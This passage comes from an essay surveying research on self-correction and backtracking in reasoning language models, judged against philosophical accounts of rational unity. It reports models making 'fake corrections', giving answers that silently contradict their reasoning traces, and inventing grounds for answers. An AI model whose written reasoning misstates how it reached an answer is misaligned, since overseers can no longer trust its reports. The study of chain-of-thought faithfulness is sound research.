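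Reward doesn't always make revision more common. In 2026, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that changes of strategy became neither more frequent nor reliably more useful during training. In mathematics, these changes mostly accompanied wrong answers, so the reward would not have tended to reinforce them.

Even when training increases checking, the checking may not improve. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) describes tiny networks, with 4 and 16 million parameters, that learned to multiply and had the option of verifying their steps. Reinforcement learning encouraged verification when further exploration was likely to lead to a correct answer. After this training, the networks multiplied more accurately and rejected fewer correct steps, but they also accepted more faulty ones.

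### Habits that let a model learn

If reinforcement can only amplify what a model already does, models with different habits should learn at different rates. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The team gave Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B the same reinforcement learning. Both started poorly, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%.

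Qwen checked its results and backtracked from the start, whereas Llama rarely did either. To test whether this explained the gap, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these behaviours, along with setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Llama then matched Qwen after the same reinforcement learning, which strengthened checking and backtracking while the other two behaviours faded. Examples with empty reasoning, or with placeholder tokens of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone didn't help.

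The researchers then trained Llama only on examples that showed the right behaviours but ended in a wrong solution. Llama did just as well as with correct examples. However, the reinforcement learning that followed still rewarded only right answers. The faulty examples gave Llama a habit of checking and trying again, and the reward then reinforced that habit when it led to right answers.

Liu and colleagues found that the same Llama model averaged 6.8% on mathematics tests after reinforcement learning, and 14.8% if it first had extra pretraining on mathematical text. To test whether a general shortage of mathematics in pretraining explained the gap between Llama and Qwen, Gandhi and colleagues prepared two sets of mathematical documents, each of 8.3 million tokens, one rich in the four behaviours and one nearly without them. Only the set rich in these behaviours brought Llama up to Qwen's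 level.

Later work gives reasonable support to the link between a model's initial habits and its later learning. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), treats the link as causal and cites further work in which frequent backtracking in the training data made reinforcement learning more stable. It also acknowledges that reflection mostly confirms answers during use, and identifies better first attempts as the main benefit, as Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning results suggested.

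Countdown is a poor test of rational unity, however. If one combination gives 280 and the next gives 32, the two results don't conflict. The player abandons the first because it missed the target. A model could become excellent at this kind of backtracking without having to reconcile two of its claims.

The way Qwen checked its work also changed during training. At first it put its checks into words, writing for instance that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high". As it was trained further on the reward, it still tried one combination after another until it found the answer, but it stopped commenting on them.

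### Demonstrations with the wrong content

Many reasoning models learn from another model's traces, so researchers can test which features of those traces matter. Li, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces by Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, and also on damaged versions of those traces (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, 2025). The table gives average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems.

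| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

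Small differences in the average mean little because it includes the short AIME exam, but the broad pattern is clear. The model could learn from traces full of arithmetic errors, up to a point, and from traces without the word "wait", but it gained nothing from traces whose steps no longer followed from one another.

The model trained on shuffled steps is the best example in these studies of revision language used as an empty habit. More than 92% of its answers began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It also cited earlier calculations that it had never made. Another model, trained with two thirds of the steps deleted, used such keywords 45 times as often as the original did but was less accurate. Evidently, either the keywords or the gain in accuracy can occur without the other.

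Li and colleagues conclude that the logical structure of a trace matters more than the content of its steps. This is consistent with the view that revision tracks relations between steps, but the experiment shows only that accuracy depends on such relations in the training text. The trained model might have learned only which kinds of step usually follow others.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) report a stranger result in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small networks from scratch to find paths through mazes, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells to explore, always takes the most promising one, and returns to an earlier route when the current one looks worse. Its traces therefore contain a formal kind of backtracking, and a program can check every line.

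The researchers then swapped the traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the search through a different maze. On one type of maze, a network trained on paths alone solved 10% of the test problems, one trained on proper traces solved 79.9%, and one trained on swapped traces solved 83.3%. Networks trained and tested on cave-like mazes solved 56.2% with proper traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. The networks trained on swapped traces never produced a valid search. Their traces described dead ends and returns unrelated to the maze being solved, but the paths that followed were usually correct.

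This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose model did worst with steps from other problems. But Li and colleagues mixed steps from many problems within one trace, while Valmeekam and colleagues moved whole traces between problems, so each stayed internally coherent. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a uniform pattern in the traces helps a network more than their meaning does. When they swapped only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as they swapped more.

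After reinforcement learning, the accuracy of the network trained on proper traces rose from 56.2% to 89.1% on the cave mazes, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the network trained on the other type of maze, validity stayed at about 98%, so reinforcement learning doesn't always make traces less valid.

These results can't safely be applied directly to R1, because the networks had never been trained on language and the experiments on altered traces show that some steps in larger models do change the answer. But Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the mazes, and they cite a 2026 companion study with similar findings on question answering. *Position* (2025) concludes more generally that researchers shouldn't read intermediate tokens as a record of thought. At the least, when an accurate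 model's trace contains backtracking, its accuracy may not come from what the backtracking appears to do.

### Training for correction itself

Some developers train models directly to correct themselves, by rewarding successful corrections or showing examples of them. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes such a method and tests it on Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. A plan can consist entirely of legal moves and still take apart something useful, so checking moves one at a time isn't enough.

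Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B backtracked often and in the proper form, but still couldn't solve the puzzles. Fine-tuning on correct solutions alone raised its success rate to 29%, with hardly any backtracking. Fine-tuning that included failures and recoveries raised it to 50%. The second model solved nearly 700 puzzles that the first did not, and backtracking helped in a little over 11% of them. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps from choosing better moves to begin with.

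A smaller example, *KG-Reasoner* (2026), reports that backtracking and error-correction data also improve searches through databases of linked facts. Training can clearly instil correction. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro accept this, citing earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, but ask whether rewarding revision improves reasoning or only reinforces a habit of reacting to uncertainty.

A grader can reward correction without rewarding consistency. If it rewards changing 30 to 40, it will do so whether or not the model also withdraws the 70. It could even teach a model to propose a wrong answer first in order to correct it. To reward consistency itself, a developer would have to grade how all the steps relate to one another, which is the kind of grading that DeepSeek avoided.

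### The argument from origin

Imitation explains the form of revisions well. Base models write "Wait" and "think again" because people do. DeepSeek also trained R1 on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style before its reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek chose some of R1's style. R1-Zero did not get these examples.

But a phrase's origin doesn't determine its current function. A woman who picked up "hang on" from her mother may still say it only when she has noticed a mistake. Models can even perform the function without the phrase. Qwen kept searching in Countdown after it stopped commenting, and the model that Cui and Ye studied reversed its answers without writing anything.

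Selection by reward is better evidence of what a behaviour does than imitation is. If revising had made no difference to the answers, rewarding answers would not have consistently favoured more of it. But selection also preserves features that merely accompany the ones it favours, as when hearts evolved to pump blood and also make a sound. GRPO gives every token in a successful trace the same credit, so a useless "Wait" can become more common along with a useful change of method.

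Where revision has a function, it is probably to raise the proportion of right answers, since that is what training rewards. Noticing a contradiction can do this, but so can trying again or checking a result against the question. An unresolved contradiction lowers the reward if it makes the answer wrong, but not if it leaves the answer intact, like a 70 that the model never withdraws. We should therefore expect reinforcement to produce some sensitivity to contradictions that affect the answer and little to others, whereas Rovane's committed thinker would care about both.

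That is a prediction about what training favours, and a trained model may do more or less than that. A habit that began because it was rewarded could still become a commitment, like the pupil's habit of checking her work.

### Copied revisions and rewarded ones

Distilled models offer a partial test of how much the origin of revision matters. They learn by imitating another model's traces, so no reward has selected their own revisions. If selection gives revision its function, copied revisions might serve that function less well.

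Reinforcement may mostly teach a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation changes the abilities more. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steers base models' activations toward particular reasoning behaviours at moments picked out by a reasoning model. When the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement alone, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between it and the base model. It closed much less of the gap for distilled models of the same size. However, *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) traces sentences in distilled models' output to their likely source and finds that the student models already reflected to some degree before distillation strengthened the habit.

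*ReJump* (2025) reports that distilled models copy their teacher's pattern of checking and changing course. Their attempts succeed less often than their base models' attempts, but they try a larger number and a wider variety of solutions, so they end up more accurate. Copied revision can therefore be useful, at least as a way of getting more attempts. A preliminary comparison of two 32-billion-parameter models found that QwQ-32B, which was trained by reinforcement learning, explored and verified more than a model distilled from R1. It also more often kept going after it no longer needed to.

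That comparison is imperfect because *Base Models Know How to Reason* classes QwQ-32B as a mixed case, trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that distilled models depend more on words such as "wait", but those models were also smaller, so size may explain some of the difference.

Kang and colleagues come closer to a fair test. They counted revisions in both distilled models and models trained with reinforcement learning, and found that both kinds mostly confirmed their first answer. They also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, one of which had already been distilled from R1's traces. Rewarding that model for right answers made the habit of revising that it had copied hardly any more useful after the first answer, although the count can't show whether the model had become better at correcting itself before that point.

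## How far a correction reaches

When a model corrects a mistake in its reasoning trace, it may have to apply the correction to a step three lines later, or to the final answer. Staying consistent across separate conversations is even harder, because the model can't access one conversation from another.

Classical AI had programs, called truth maintenance systems, designed to track which beliefs depend on which. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes them as recording the justification for each belief as assumptions change. In the running example, such a system would record that the 30 depends on the 70, and that the 3/10 chance depends on the 30. Withdrawing the 70 would then put both in question, even before anyone had worked out that the right figure is 60. A language model keeps no explicit record of this kind.

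### Repairing an error or its source

Jiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct these dependencies. They used strong language models to find the errors in a trace and link each one to the nearest earlier error that had probably caused it. On a sample of 500 pairs, the model's causal judgments matched those of human experts 94% of the time. The linked errors form trees, and Qwen3-8B's first solutions on AIME 2025 contained about seven trees on average, with about seven errors in each.

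The researchers then corrected single errors and let the model continue. When they fixed an error but not its source, the source soon produced another error in 84% of cases. When they fixed the source, the finished tree had 58% fewer errors than without the fix, and that count may include errors written before the fix. So changing 3/10 to 2/5 does little good while the 70 is still there, but changing the 70 improves much of what follows. The researchers chose what to correct, so this doesn't show that a model would find the source itself.

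Researchers inserted prompts signalling that there was an error in the first fifth of Qwen3-8B's reasoning trace. While the model was still on its first solution, it made a genuine correction in 67% of cases. In another 32%, it made what the researchers call a fake correction, changing the wording but continuing to reason from the original mistake. Once it had moved on to later solutions, fake corrections rose to 64% and refusals to 31%, leaving about 5% genuine.

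A fake correction is very close to continuation (b), where the model changes 70 to 60 and keeps the 30. It also counts against the model on the sixth test, since the prompt had signalled the lapse. The later figures are slightly weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because a new solution may not use the faulty step. We also can't tell how many of the genuine corrections came from the model simply agreeing with the prompt, because there are no false alarms for comparison, where the prompt signals a lapse that didn't happen.

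In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted steps whose consequences they could work out in advance. Partway through a trace on a multiple-choice question, they added a restatement of the options with every letter shifted by one, so that A became B. The model's conclusion should also shift by one letter if it adopts the new lettering, and stay the same if it openly rejects it. In other trials, they added a mistake to the option the model had chosen, which should lead it to choose another unless it notices the mistake.

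Six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters behaved in one of these two ways in 46% to 58% of cases on GPQA-Diamond and 49% to 68% on easier factual questions. Larger models generally did better, but reinforcement learning made little difference.

The effect of the inserted step depended heavily on its phrasing. On the science questions, QwQ-32B's conclusion was consistent with either the new lettering or an explicit rejection of it in 40% of cases when the step read as ordinary reasoning, and in 69% when it read as a second look at the options. All six models showed a gap in the same direction. Apparently a change affects later steps more when the text presents it as a revision, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that revision language is only decoration.

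The absolute scores are less informative. The question still had the original lettering, so a model that ignored the false restatement and kept its letter had the question right. But the researchers classified every continuation as openly correcting the false step or following it, so they would presumably have counted such a model as following the step and failing to draw the consequence.

### Contradictions that stay in the text

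Contradictions also appear in traces that nobody has altered. In *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), eight language models wrote out their reasoning on problems that ask for the best explanation of some evidence, such as a set of symptoms. A judging model marked the contradictions that the reasoning never resolved. These were more common in traces that ended in a wrong answer, even in the first few steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Those traces also had more backtracking around the middle. Hard problems may cause the contradictions, the backtracking and the wrong answers, and the researchers didn't systematically check the judging model's work. Still, if backtracking mostly removed contradictions, we would expect traces with more backtracking to have fewer unresolved contradictions.

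Reasoning training seems to help a model notice a contradiction in its input. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) placed contradictions in the premises of logic problems. Five ordinary chat models never reported them, while six small reasoning models reported them in 10% to 71% of trials when the contradiction came at the start. These figures come from few trials per model, and even the best model missed many contradictions.

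Silent corrections leave a different kind of contradiction. In one school word problem, GPT-4o let y stand for the number of bananas in a basket and wrote y = 2 × y, which is true only if y is zero. Two steps later it used y = 2 × 70 = 140, which was correct, but it did not withdraw the earlier equation. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in five non-reasoning models and found them in at most about 2% of correct solutions. They attributed most of these cases to the models having seen the problems in training. A model that has effectively memorised an answer can give it even when its written steps are wrong.

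Silent correction is much more common after a planted error. Phan and colleagues, for example, found that models concluded $20 and then answered $18. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes after a wrong step is inserted. The model may correct the error in writing, carry it forward, or bypass it by computing the right result as if the wrong step weren't there. Written corrections were almost absent on arithmetic and logical expressions, but made up as much as 66% on tasks that call for a judgment about language, such as spotting sarcasm. However, the automatic labels tended to count bypasses as corrections. Human annotators of 500 cases favored the stricter definition of correction, which requires some sign that the model has dealt with the wrong claim.

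That stricter definition is also the right one for Rovane's purposes, because a bypass leaves the false claim in place for the next step to build on, and the model has not settled which of the two claims it stands by. A bypass does protect the answer, and it shows that the network doesn't have to follow its own text. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats such cases as evidence that the answer came from computation outside the written steps.

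### From the trace to the answer

After its trace, a reasoning model writes an answer, often with a short explanation. To test whether the answer follows from the trace, Xiong and colleagues changed how the trace ended. In one version, they added a bare statement that a different option was correct. In another, they added an argument for that option, written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often four of the six models then gave the answer that the altered trace ended with.

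| Model | Science, bare statement | Science, argued | Facts, bare statement | Facts, argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B trained on R1's traces | 41% | 27% | 75% | 30% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's traces | 17% | 43% | 74% | 90% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 15% | 28% | 42% | 59% |
| QwQ-32B | 17% | 21% | 10% | 12% |

Skywork-OR1 is the Qwen model from the row above with further reinforcement learning, so those two rows give a fairly clean comparison. Rewarding the model for right answers made its answers depend less on how the trace ended. QwQ-32B, which also had reinforcement learning, mostly ignored the new ending, whether or not an argument came with it.

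Low figures here aren't necessarily bad. The altered ending contradicts pages of reasoning, and a thinker who weighed all of it should often reject a bare statement at the end. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that departing from the ending can improve accuracy, but they were measuring whether a person reading the trace could predict the answer. From Rovane's point of view, the larger distilled model does best, because it changed its answer more often when the ending gave reasons than when it only stated a conclusion. The 8-billion-parameter model did the opposite.

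More troublingly, the explanation a model writes after its trace can involve new reasoning. In one example, QwQ-32B's trace ended by choosing option B, 39%, for a survey question about Tunisia. When the researchers made it answer at once, it gave B. When it could write an explanation first, it argued that figures of 39% or higher didn't fit the data and answered A, without acknowledging that it had overturned the trace's conclusion. On the science questions, allowing an explanation changed most models' answers about 30% of the time or more.

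### Across turns and conversations

Giving a model new evidence also tests how far a revision reaches. Salimi and colleagues gave eight models the evidence about a series of cyberattacks in four to six instalments, and asked after each one who was responsible. In 78.5% of 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Their accuracy figures imply that about 326 of the first answers were wrong, and that only 7 of those had become right by the end. The smallest model changed its answer in nearly half of its episodes and never reached the right one. The models may not have known the right group. The researchers had also turned the models' built-in reasoning off or down to a minimum, so the result is only weak evidence of how they would revise their answers with full reasoning.

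Researchers can test whether a model's answers are compatible by asking related questions in separate conversations, where it can't see its other answers. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. Giving the same answer to both is a contradiction. To exclude occasional slips, they asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if the model was far more accurate on one question than on its reverse and the errors fitted a general lean toward yes or no.

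GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself in this systematic way on 13.5% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1.84% without its reasoning mode and 0.04% with it. Claude's rate rose slightly with much longer reasoning, because it began inventing grounds for answers it had previously declined to give.

In the contradictions that remain, each answer can look reasonable by itself. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no. When asked the reverse, it reasoned that places on different continents aren't south of one another in any meaningful sense, and again answered no. It answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200 and to the second 126 times. This is the inconsistency among reasons that Rovane worried about in the philosophy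 department.

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked each of 350 logic questions in five forms, using double negatives and similar changes. A model passed a set only if it answered all five forms correctly. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly but passed only 60.3% of the sets. With its reasoning setting on high, it passed 85.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini, built as a reasoning model, passed 96.9%.

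The larger GPT-5.4 passed 86.6% of the sets both with and without reasoning, but its scores on two types of question changed greatly. Reasoning raised its score on questions with stacked negatives from 50% to 94%. It lowered the score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%, because the model wrongly answered 119 times out of 250 that the matter couldn't be determined. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also reports that models often judge related tasks inconsistently.

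All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the failures. A model that got each form right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would pass only about 86% of the sets. More importantly, nothing in one run compares its answer with another run's. When reasoning makes separate runs more compatible, it must be by making each answer more accurate. Kolodny describes this kind of coherence as a by-product, and it would look the same in a system with no concern for consistency.

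### Stating a rule and breaking it

A model can also break a rule it has just stated. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, studied this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions from psychology. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

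Eight models had to produce four new questions of this type, each with a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying existing test items. In half of the sessions the models invented questions, and in the other half they looked for trick questions that weren't already in the test. Unlike a mathematics problem, the task has countless good answers, so a model can't rely on a known solution. Three language models judged the results, and a question failed if any of them objected. The model that produced it then explained what had gone wrong, wrote itself advice, and tried again with that advice in its prompt.

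The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%. However, when a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first 85% of the time (484 of 567 cases), which has become the study's headline figure. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would have produced a match in about 75% of cases, so the models repeated their particular mistakes only about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict.

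Asking for a replacement worked about as well as giving the model its own keywords or step-by-step instructions, so most of the benefit seems to have come from trying again. A written explanation of the error helped somewhat more. Weatherhead and colleagues found no advantage for reasoning models and report a slightly smaller improvement for them, but the pass rates they list for each model give the same average improvement for both groups, about 22 points.

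In one session, o4-mini noted that it mustn't copy from the test. It then decided that a riddle about spreading lily pads was widely shared but not part of the test, and submitted it. The riddle is one of the test's standard items. On the second attempt, the model defended its choice and submitted the riddle again.

o4-mini did apply the rule to the riddle, but it got a fact wrong. The researchers add that models can list the original test items when asked. If that holds for o4-mini, the model had both the rule and the knowledge needed to follow it but failed to combine them. Rovane's ideal requires an agent to combine them, even if it would have recalled the knowledge only had the question been put differently.

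A model that states a rule and then breaks it once may still be committed to it, as Pettit's smoker may still be committed to stopping. But the smoker's agreement to stop has to make some difference, perhaps in an attempt to cut down or in how he takes the criticism. If a model's statement of a rule never made any difference, the model would only be describing the rule.

Work on Moore's paradox suggests how a model could describe a rule without being bound by it. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" can be true but is absurd to assert. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Assertion and Belief* that 12 models largely recognise the absurdity, and accept the sentence much more readily when the speaker is just reading the first half off a worksheet. But when a model had to work out what a speaker's words revealed, it didn't expect the speaker to follow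 the norms it followed when choosing what to assert. Reasoning made this mismatch more frequent, and in many traces the model simply recalled the paradox by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned it as "a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers".

The results on trick questions fall in between. Advice a model wrote for itself usually added little to a second attempt, which suggests that the rules in it were mostly descriptions. Explanations helped a little, so the text had some effect. The researchers didn't give people the task, so it isn't clear how people would have done. The models also reflected in separate calls, with their advice pasted into a new prompt, so revision in the middle of a trace may work better.

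### Consistency within one point of view

A good reply to much of this evidence is that people are also consistent only locally. The woman deciding about Lisbon held two incompatible beliefs about its rents until she had to consider them together to decide.

Rovane's account allows for this because it ties a deliberative point of view to a project, and one human life can contain several such points of view. If each conversation with a model has its own project, then contradictory answers in two conversations need not be more irrational than a disagreement between two people who have never met. The contradiction is in one respect easier to excuse in a model than in a person, because a person can usually remember what she said yesterday, while a run has no access to other runs unless someone supplies the text.

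List and Pettit's standard would be harder to meet, because it requires robustness, and reversing the order of two names in a question is a very slight change. If the system being judged is the trained network rather than a single trace, Gemini's two answers about the river count against it.

The reply also covers only what happens between conversations. Fake corrections, and answers that differ from the trace without acknowledgment, occur within a single piece of reasoning about one problem, where Rovane's ideal fully applies.

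Comparing runs can also help explain the answer in a single run. Gemini's argument about hemispheres was sound, and someone who read only that trace would think the argument had determined the answer. Gemini's response to the reversed question suggests that a leaning toward "no" was at least partly responsible. Arcuschin and colleagues found such leanings partly encoded in a model's activations before the reasoning began, though they allow that a change of wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. If the leaning did determine the answer, the argument didn't control the conclusion even in the run where the two agreed. For R1, this concern applies to about 18 of the 4,834 pairs, so it gives little reason to dismiss R1's reasoning in general.

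A fairer test of unity would put both of Gemini's answers into one conversation. The model would then have to withdraw one or explain why hemispheres matter for the river but not for the salt flat. It should also apply whichever standard it settles on to the next question about two places on different continents.

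## One deliberator or several voices

When a model writes "Wait" and rejects its last step, the text can read as one thinker reconsidering or as a second speaker interrupting the first. The choice affects how to interpret a contradiction that the trace never resolves. It is a failure of unity if one agent produced it, but two agents who disagree may each be consistent.

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) make the most developed case for several voices. They propose that reasoning models reach better answers by simulating a conversation among different perspectives. They leave open whether a trace is a simulated group or a single mind simulating a group.

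### Counting the voices

The researchers collected traces from R1, QwQ-32B and four ordinary models on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four behaviours in each trace:

- a question that the trace goes on to answer;
- a shift to a different idea or approach;
- a conflict, which means disagreeing with or correcting another perspective ("Wait, that can't be right");
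- a reconciliation, which brings conflicting views together ("So perhaps both are true if...").

Under this scheme, correcting 70 to 60 counts as a conflict. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning models' traces contained at least two instances of each behaviour, after controlling for the problem and trace length.

| Behaviour | R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5-32B |
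|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict | +1.2 | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

R1's lead in conflict is small enough to be due to chance, although conflict is the category that includes corrections. Its lead in reconciliation is much clearer.

These behaviours were more common on harder problems. Traces on graduate-level science questions averaged about six conflicts and three reconciliations, while those on simple true-or-false expressions averaged about 0.5 of each. Conflicts can outnumber reconciliations even when all of them are settled, because one reconciliation can settle several conflicts, and often one side is wrong, which leaves nothing to combine.

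Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each trace contained, answered a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, and assigned every passage to one of them. It found five perspectives in an R1 trace on an organic chemistry problem, including a sceptical verifier and an expert who recalls similar reactions. It found only one in V3's trace on the same problem, which reached the wrong answer. Gemini found seven in R1's trace for a task that only required rewriting one sentence.

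### What a judging model can establish

Gemini's counts agreed well with GPT-5.2's but less well with a human rater's. Agreement with the human rater was 0.86 for conflict but only 0.66 for reconciliation, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also gave Gemini transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated strongly with the true number, and in debates between two people it attributed 82% of the text to the right speaker.

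So a judging model can establish that R1's traces read more like conversations than V3's do, but not that a trace has more than one thinker behind it. Gemini's instructions listed corrections, moves from calculating to checking, and words such as "wait" and "actually" as possible signs of a new perspective, and told it to treat each identifiable shift as a boundary. Under these instructions, one person who checked her own sum could be counted as two voices. The debates can't reveal this problem because each had at least two speakers. Transcripts of one person thinking aloud would have been a better test.

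A judge that relies on a line's form can also miss that an objection has no content. In the sentence-rewriting trace, R1 proposes "I hurled my hatred into the blazing fire" and then writes "Wait, that's not a word." The researchers quote this objection as an example of disagreement, and it has that form, but it gives no reason to withdraw anything, since every word in the proposal is a real word.

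### Steering and training toward conversation

If conversation helps a model reason, making its traces more conversational should improve its answers. The researchers tested this on Countdown, the number game, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces. They chose a feature of the model's activations that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27% to 55%, and steering against it lowered accuracy to 24%. After adjusting for length, strengthening the feature added an average of about one conflict, 0.4 reconciliations, 0.9 backtracks and nearly six checks per trace.

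With an effect this large, the conversational style is hard to dismiss as decoration. But Countdown rewards trying many combinations, which one persistent player can do alone. In the researchers' example, the steered trace is many times longer than the unsteered one and finds the answer after a long search. The unsteered trace soon stops, having used numbers that the puzzle doesn't allow. The researchers attribute most of the gain to a direct effect of steering and a smaller part to checking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. They don't list backtracking among these strategies.

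Steering also activated a wider range of features that the researchers classified as related to personality or expertise, which they take as further evidence of diverse voices. Language models wrote the descriptions used for this classification, and some of the descriptions are doubtful. One feature is described as social interaction and community engagement in the list of personality features, but as integers in the list of expertise features. The model was solving arithmetic puzzles, so the second description seems more likely to be right.

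The researchers also fitted a statistical model to explain why reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary ones. It included links from each conversational behaviour, and from social roles such as asking and disagreeing, to backtracking and three other strategies. In the results for R1, the total advantage in accuracy was 0.26. The behaviours and roles contributed 0.07 directly and only 0.01 through all four strategies together, so any effect of conflict or reconciliation that runs through backtracking is part of a very small contribution. (The listed parts add up to 0.14, although the paper defines the total as their sum.)

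A link from conflict to backtracking would be hard to interpret, because it might partly reflect two labels for the same event. A model that revises a step may well write both "Wait, that can't be right", which counts as conflict, and "Let me try again", which counts as backtracking.

The order in which the behaviours emerge during training is a little more informative. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, rewarding correct answers and the required format, and its accuracy rose from almost nothing to about 58%. Questions increased first, then conflicts and shifts of perspective, and backtracking increased after conflict did. Reconciliation hardly increased. The researchers suggest that the approaches competed rather than worked together, though there is little to reconcile when a combination of numbers fails in Countdown.

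One trace from the middle of this training shows that two voices may have little to do with each other. The task was to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. Gemini identified one perspective that tries combinations and another that comments on progress. After a comment that the approach needs rethinking, the next two attempts just reorder combinations that had already failed. The trace gives 66 + 44 + 56 − 3 as 164 and, two attempts later, gives the same sum in another order as 163, without noting the difference. It ends with the suggestion that the puzzle may be impossible, but 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 is a solution.

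In a last experiment, the researchers first trained models on either dialogues between invented characters or single-voice solutions to the same problems, and then rewarded right answers as before. After 40 steps of the second stage, Qwen reached 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with single-voice solutions, though the two later converged. For Llama-3.2-3B, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. The researchers attribute the advantage to the conversational structure. But in some of their sample dialogues one character corrects another, while the single-voice samples contain no mistakes to correct. Examples of checking and backtracking were already known to help small models learn Countdown, so the corrections may have mattered more than the number of characters. Training models on single-voice solutions with the same corrections would test which explanation is right.

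### Pooling and replacement

In one of those dialogues, disagreement corrects a mistake. The characters need to find the smallest possible sum of two whole numbers whose greatest common divisor is 8 and whose least common multiple is 112. The first character discards one of the two candidate pairs, wrongly thinking that 2 and 7 share a factor. The second points out that they don't, and the first restores the pair. Together they compare the two sums, 120 and 72, and choose 72.

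Rovane's account could support either reading of such an exchange. It allows for several agents within one human being. Her example is a student who lives in a traditional immigrant home in New York, attends an elite public high school, and may deliberate from one point of view at home and another at school. The two points of view may share basic beliefs and desires and still be distinct agents, since Rovane thinks distinct agents usually share a great many. They are distinct because other people can engage each one separately, for example by asking for its reasons and criticising them.

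By that standard, R1's sceptical verifier would have to keep the same commitments whenever it reappeared and defend them if asked, not just sound sceptical. The coding doesn't test this. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) distinguishes stable personas, which affect a model's behaviour across unrelated subjects, from more superficial roles. It cites evidence that a model playing a historical figure keeps largely the same internal representations of what is true. If the voices in a trace are roles of this kind, they probably draw on one set of beliefs.

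On Rovane's account, disagreement can also contribute to unity. She argues that once people pool their considerations, as Oppenheimer asked the Manhattan Project's scientists to do, the group's point of view cannot contain separate viewpoints, even if its members privately disagree. Several voices in a reasoning trace could therefore be part of how one agent deliberates.

The two cases differ in how a conflict ends. Suppose one voice in the running example gets 30 by subtraction and another gets 40 by counting last digits. If the trace simply continues with 40, one voice has replaced the other, even though 40 is right. If the trace explains that the counts differ because ten numbers were counted twice, it settles the conflict with a reason that applies to both counts, so someone who had defended 30 would have to accept 40.

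Access to the same text isn't enough for the voices to pool their results. Each voice in the Countdown trace had access to the others' results, yet the trace repeated sums that had already failed.

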